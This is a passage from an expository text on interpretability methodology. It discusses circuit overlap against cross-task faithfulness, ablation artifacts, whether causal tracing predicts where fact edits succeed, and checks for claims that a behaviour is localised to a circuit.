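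Cross-task faithfulness tests this directly by running one task's circuit on another task. It can also mislead if the tasks' outputs overlap heavily. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, but only because swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged. It scored 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers.

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* compared the two measures on language tasks. Its formal tasks concern grammar, word forms and word meanings, and its functional tasks involve facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. The researchers built each circuit from the fewest edges that preserved 85% of the model's performance. The table gives medians.

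| Pair of tasks | Overlap of edges | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Cross-task faithfulness separates the groups of tasks better than circuit overlap, which barely separates them. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. They conclude that formal tasks share some mechanisms, but a circuit for one formal task usually performs poorly on another, with a median faithfulness of 0.11.

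They also found that every circuit included all the model's MLPs, and that the edges common to all circuits ran from the first layers to the last. The COMPASS circuits also include most of the MLPs. If circuits for naming capital cities and for subject-verb agreement use MLPs throughout the model too, then the spread of the role circuits across layers may reflect processing that every task needs, so it is weak evidence that the model composes roles gradually.

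*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* reports that the two kinds of circuit are largely separate. These are some of its faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of edges for each circuit:

| Source of circuit | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on subject-verb agreement | Tested on gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
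| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Writing a sum out in words | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

Arithmetic circuits are useless for grammar, but the agreement circuit partly works for arithmetic. It scores 0.24, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for writing out a sum reaches 80% of the arithmetic circuit's score, even though it was not selected for calculation.

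The researchers suspect that a fixed 2.5% gives simple tasks more edges than they need. When they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85, the writing-out circuits transferred less to other tasks. COMPASS's fixed limit of 200 edges could create similar false signs of sharing between roles.

Cross-task faithfulness also has a weakness, because a circuit can score well by leaving out parts that are involved in the task. The agreement circuit's score of 1.13 means it does better than the full model, so the excluded edges must include some that work against the right answer. Overlap at least counts every selected part, whether it helps or hinders. A convincing claim about shared mechanisms would use both measures.

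### Activations that never occur naturally

Ablation can damage a model's performance in general, most clearly when a researcher sets a component to zero. The formal-functional study points out that some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that just storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A drop in performance after setting them to zero is therefore weak evidence of their function in language. Replacing a value with its average is less disruptive, but the neuron may never take that average value.

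Mondorf and colleagues found noticeably different circuits when they replaced the excluded activations with zeros instead of averages, even in cases where both circuits were highly faithful. They conclude that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as on what it includes.

Activation patching uses natural values but can still combine them unnaturally. If a researcher patches one head in the courier sentence, that head's output may fit "to the" while the rest of the residual stream fits "with the". Tests of a whole circuit mix the clean and corrupted runs much more heavily, because a small set of edges carries clean values and the rest carry corrupted ones.

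The pooling results are more open to doubt, because the average of several token vectors may not resemble any vector the model produces, and the random-group control may not have been a fair comparison.

The best way to avoid mistaking general damage for evidence of a component's role is to predict a specific new answer, which such damage is unlikely to produce. McCoy and colleagues did this when they moved an adjective to another noun. The pooling study measures only how many answers become wrong. A stronger version could merge the tokens of one word, insert the merged vector into a prompt about another word, and check whether the model gives the first word's hypernym.

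### Factual edits in unexpected layers

Doubts about causal maps go back to early work on where models store facts. Causal tracing pointed mainly to MLPs in early to middle layers, and Meng and colleagues used this finding to design ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. In GPT-J, ROME normally edits layer 6.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and tried to edit the fact there. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

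These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues report similar results with other measures of success, models and datasets, so this lack of variation is probably not the only reason tracing explains so little. If an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the model stored the fact there.

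The result does not show that tracing is wrong, because tracing is meant to find places that existing information passes through, while an edit can work wherever new information can override it. The residual stream has many such places. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to localise information. When they made the editing task more like tracing, by adding noise to the input and training the edit to restore the right answer, tracing did predict success to some extent. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

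More recent evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In both models, causal tracing agreed closely with two other localisation methods (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). Edit success across layers matched the tracing results closely in LLaDA (0.98) but much less closely in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

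The LLaDA result doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because it compares scores for windows of several layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. A map can identify the typical layer correctly and still be of little use for a particular fact. But the agreement between methods suggests that such maps reflect something stable about the model.

If adding a vector at layer 20 makes a model treat a sentence as negated, this shows only that intervening at that layer can change the answer. The model may normally process the negation much earlier.

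### Checks for a localisation claim

If a circuit is necessary for a behaviour, removing all its components at once should destroy that behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the researcher should search the remaining components for a second circuit.

The circuit should be sufficient, meaning it preserves most of the behaviour when everything outside it has corrupted values. Researchers should also report the scores of the full model and the fully corrupted model.

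A circuit should outperform random sets of components of the same size, as Oh and Demberg's did, and ideally those sets should come from the same layers as the circuit. The overlap between two circuits should also be compared with chance. If each circuit contains a random quarter of a model's components, the two will share about 6.25% of the components and together cover 43.75%, so an overlap of 0.14, the ratio of these figures, is expected by chance.

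Researchers should select the circuit using some nouns, verbs and sentence patterns, then test it on others. For semantic roles, new verbs matter most because they test binding.

Researchers who report "90% of attribution in 28 components" should say what the 90% is a share of. It could be all the attribution in the model or only the attribution on edges that survived a cut-off. If the surviving edges hold 60% of the total, 90% of that is only 54%. Researchers should also state how many components the model has.

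A circuit could pass all five checks and still only move words around. Testing for composition requires varying both parts of a phrase. If c is a component's output at the noun, the researcher can calculate:

c(small elephant) − c(small car) − c(red elephant) + c(red car)

The result is zero if the adjective and the noun make separate contributions that add up. If it is clearly different from zero, and removing only this part of the output changes what the model infers about small elephants, that is direct evidence that the component helps combine the two meanings.
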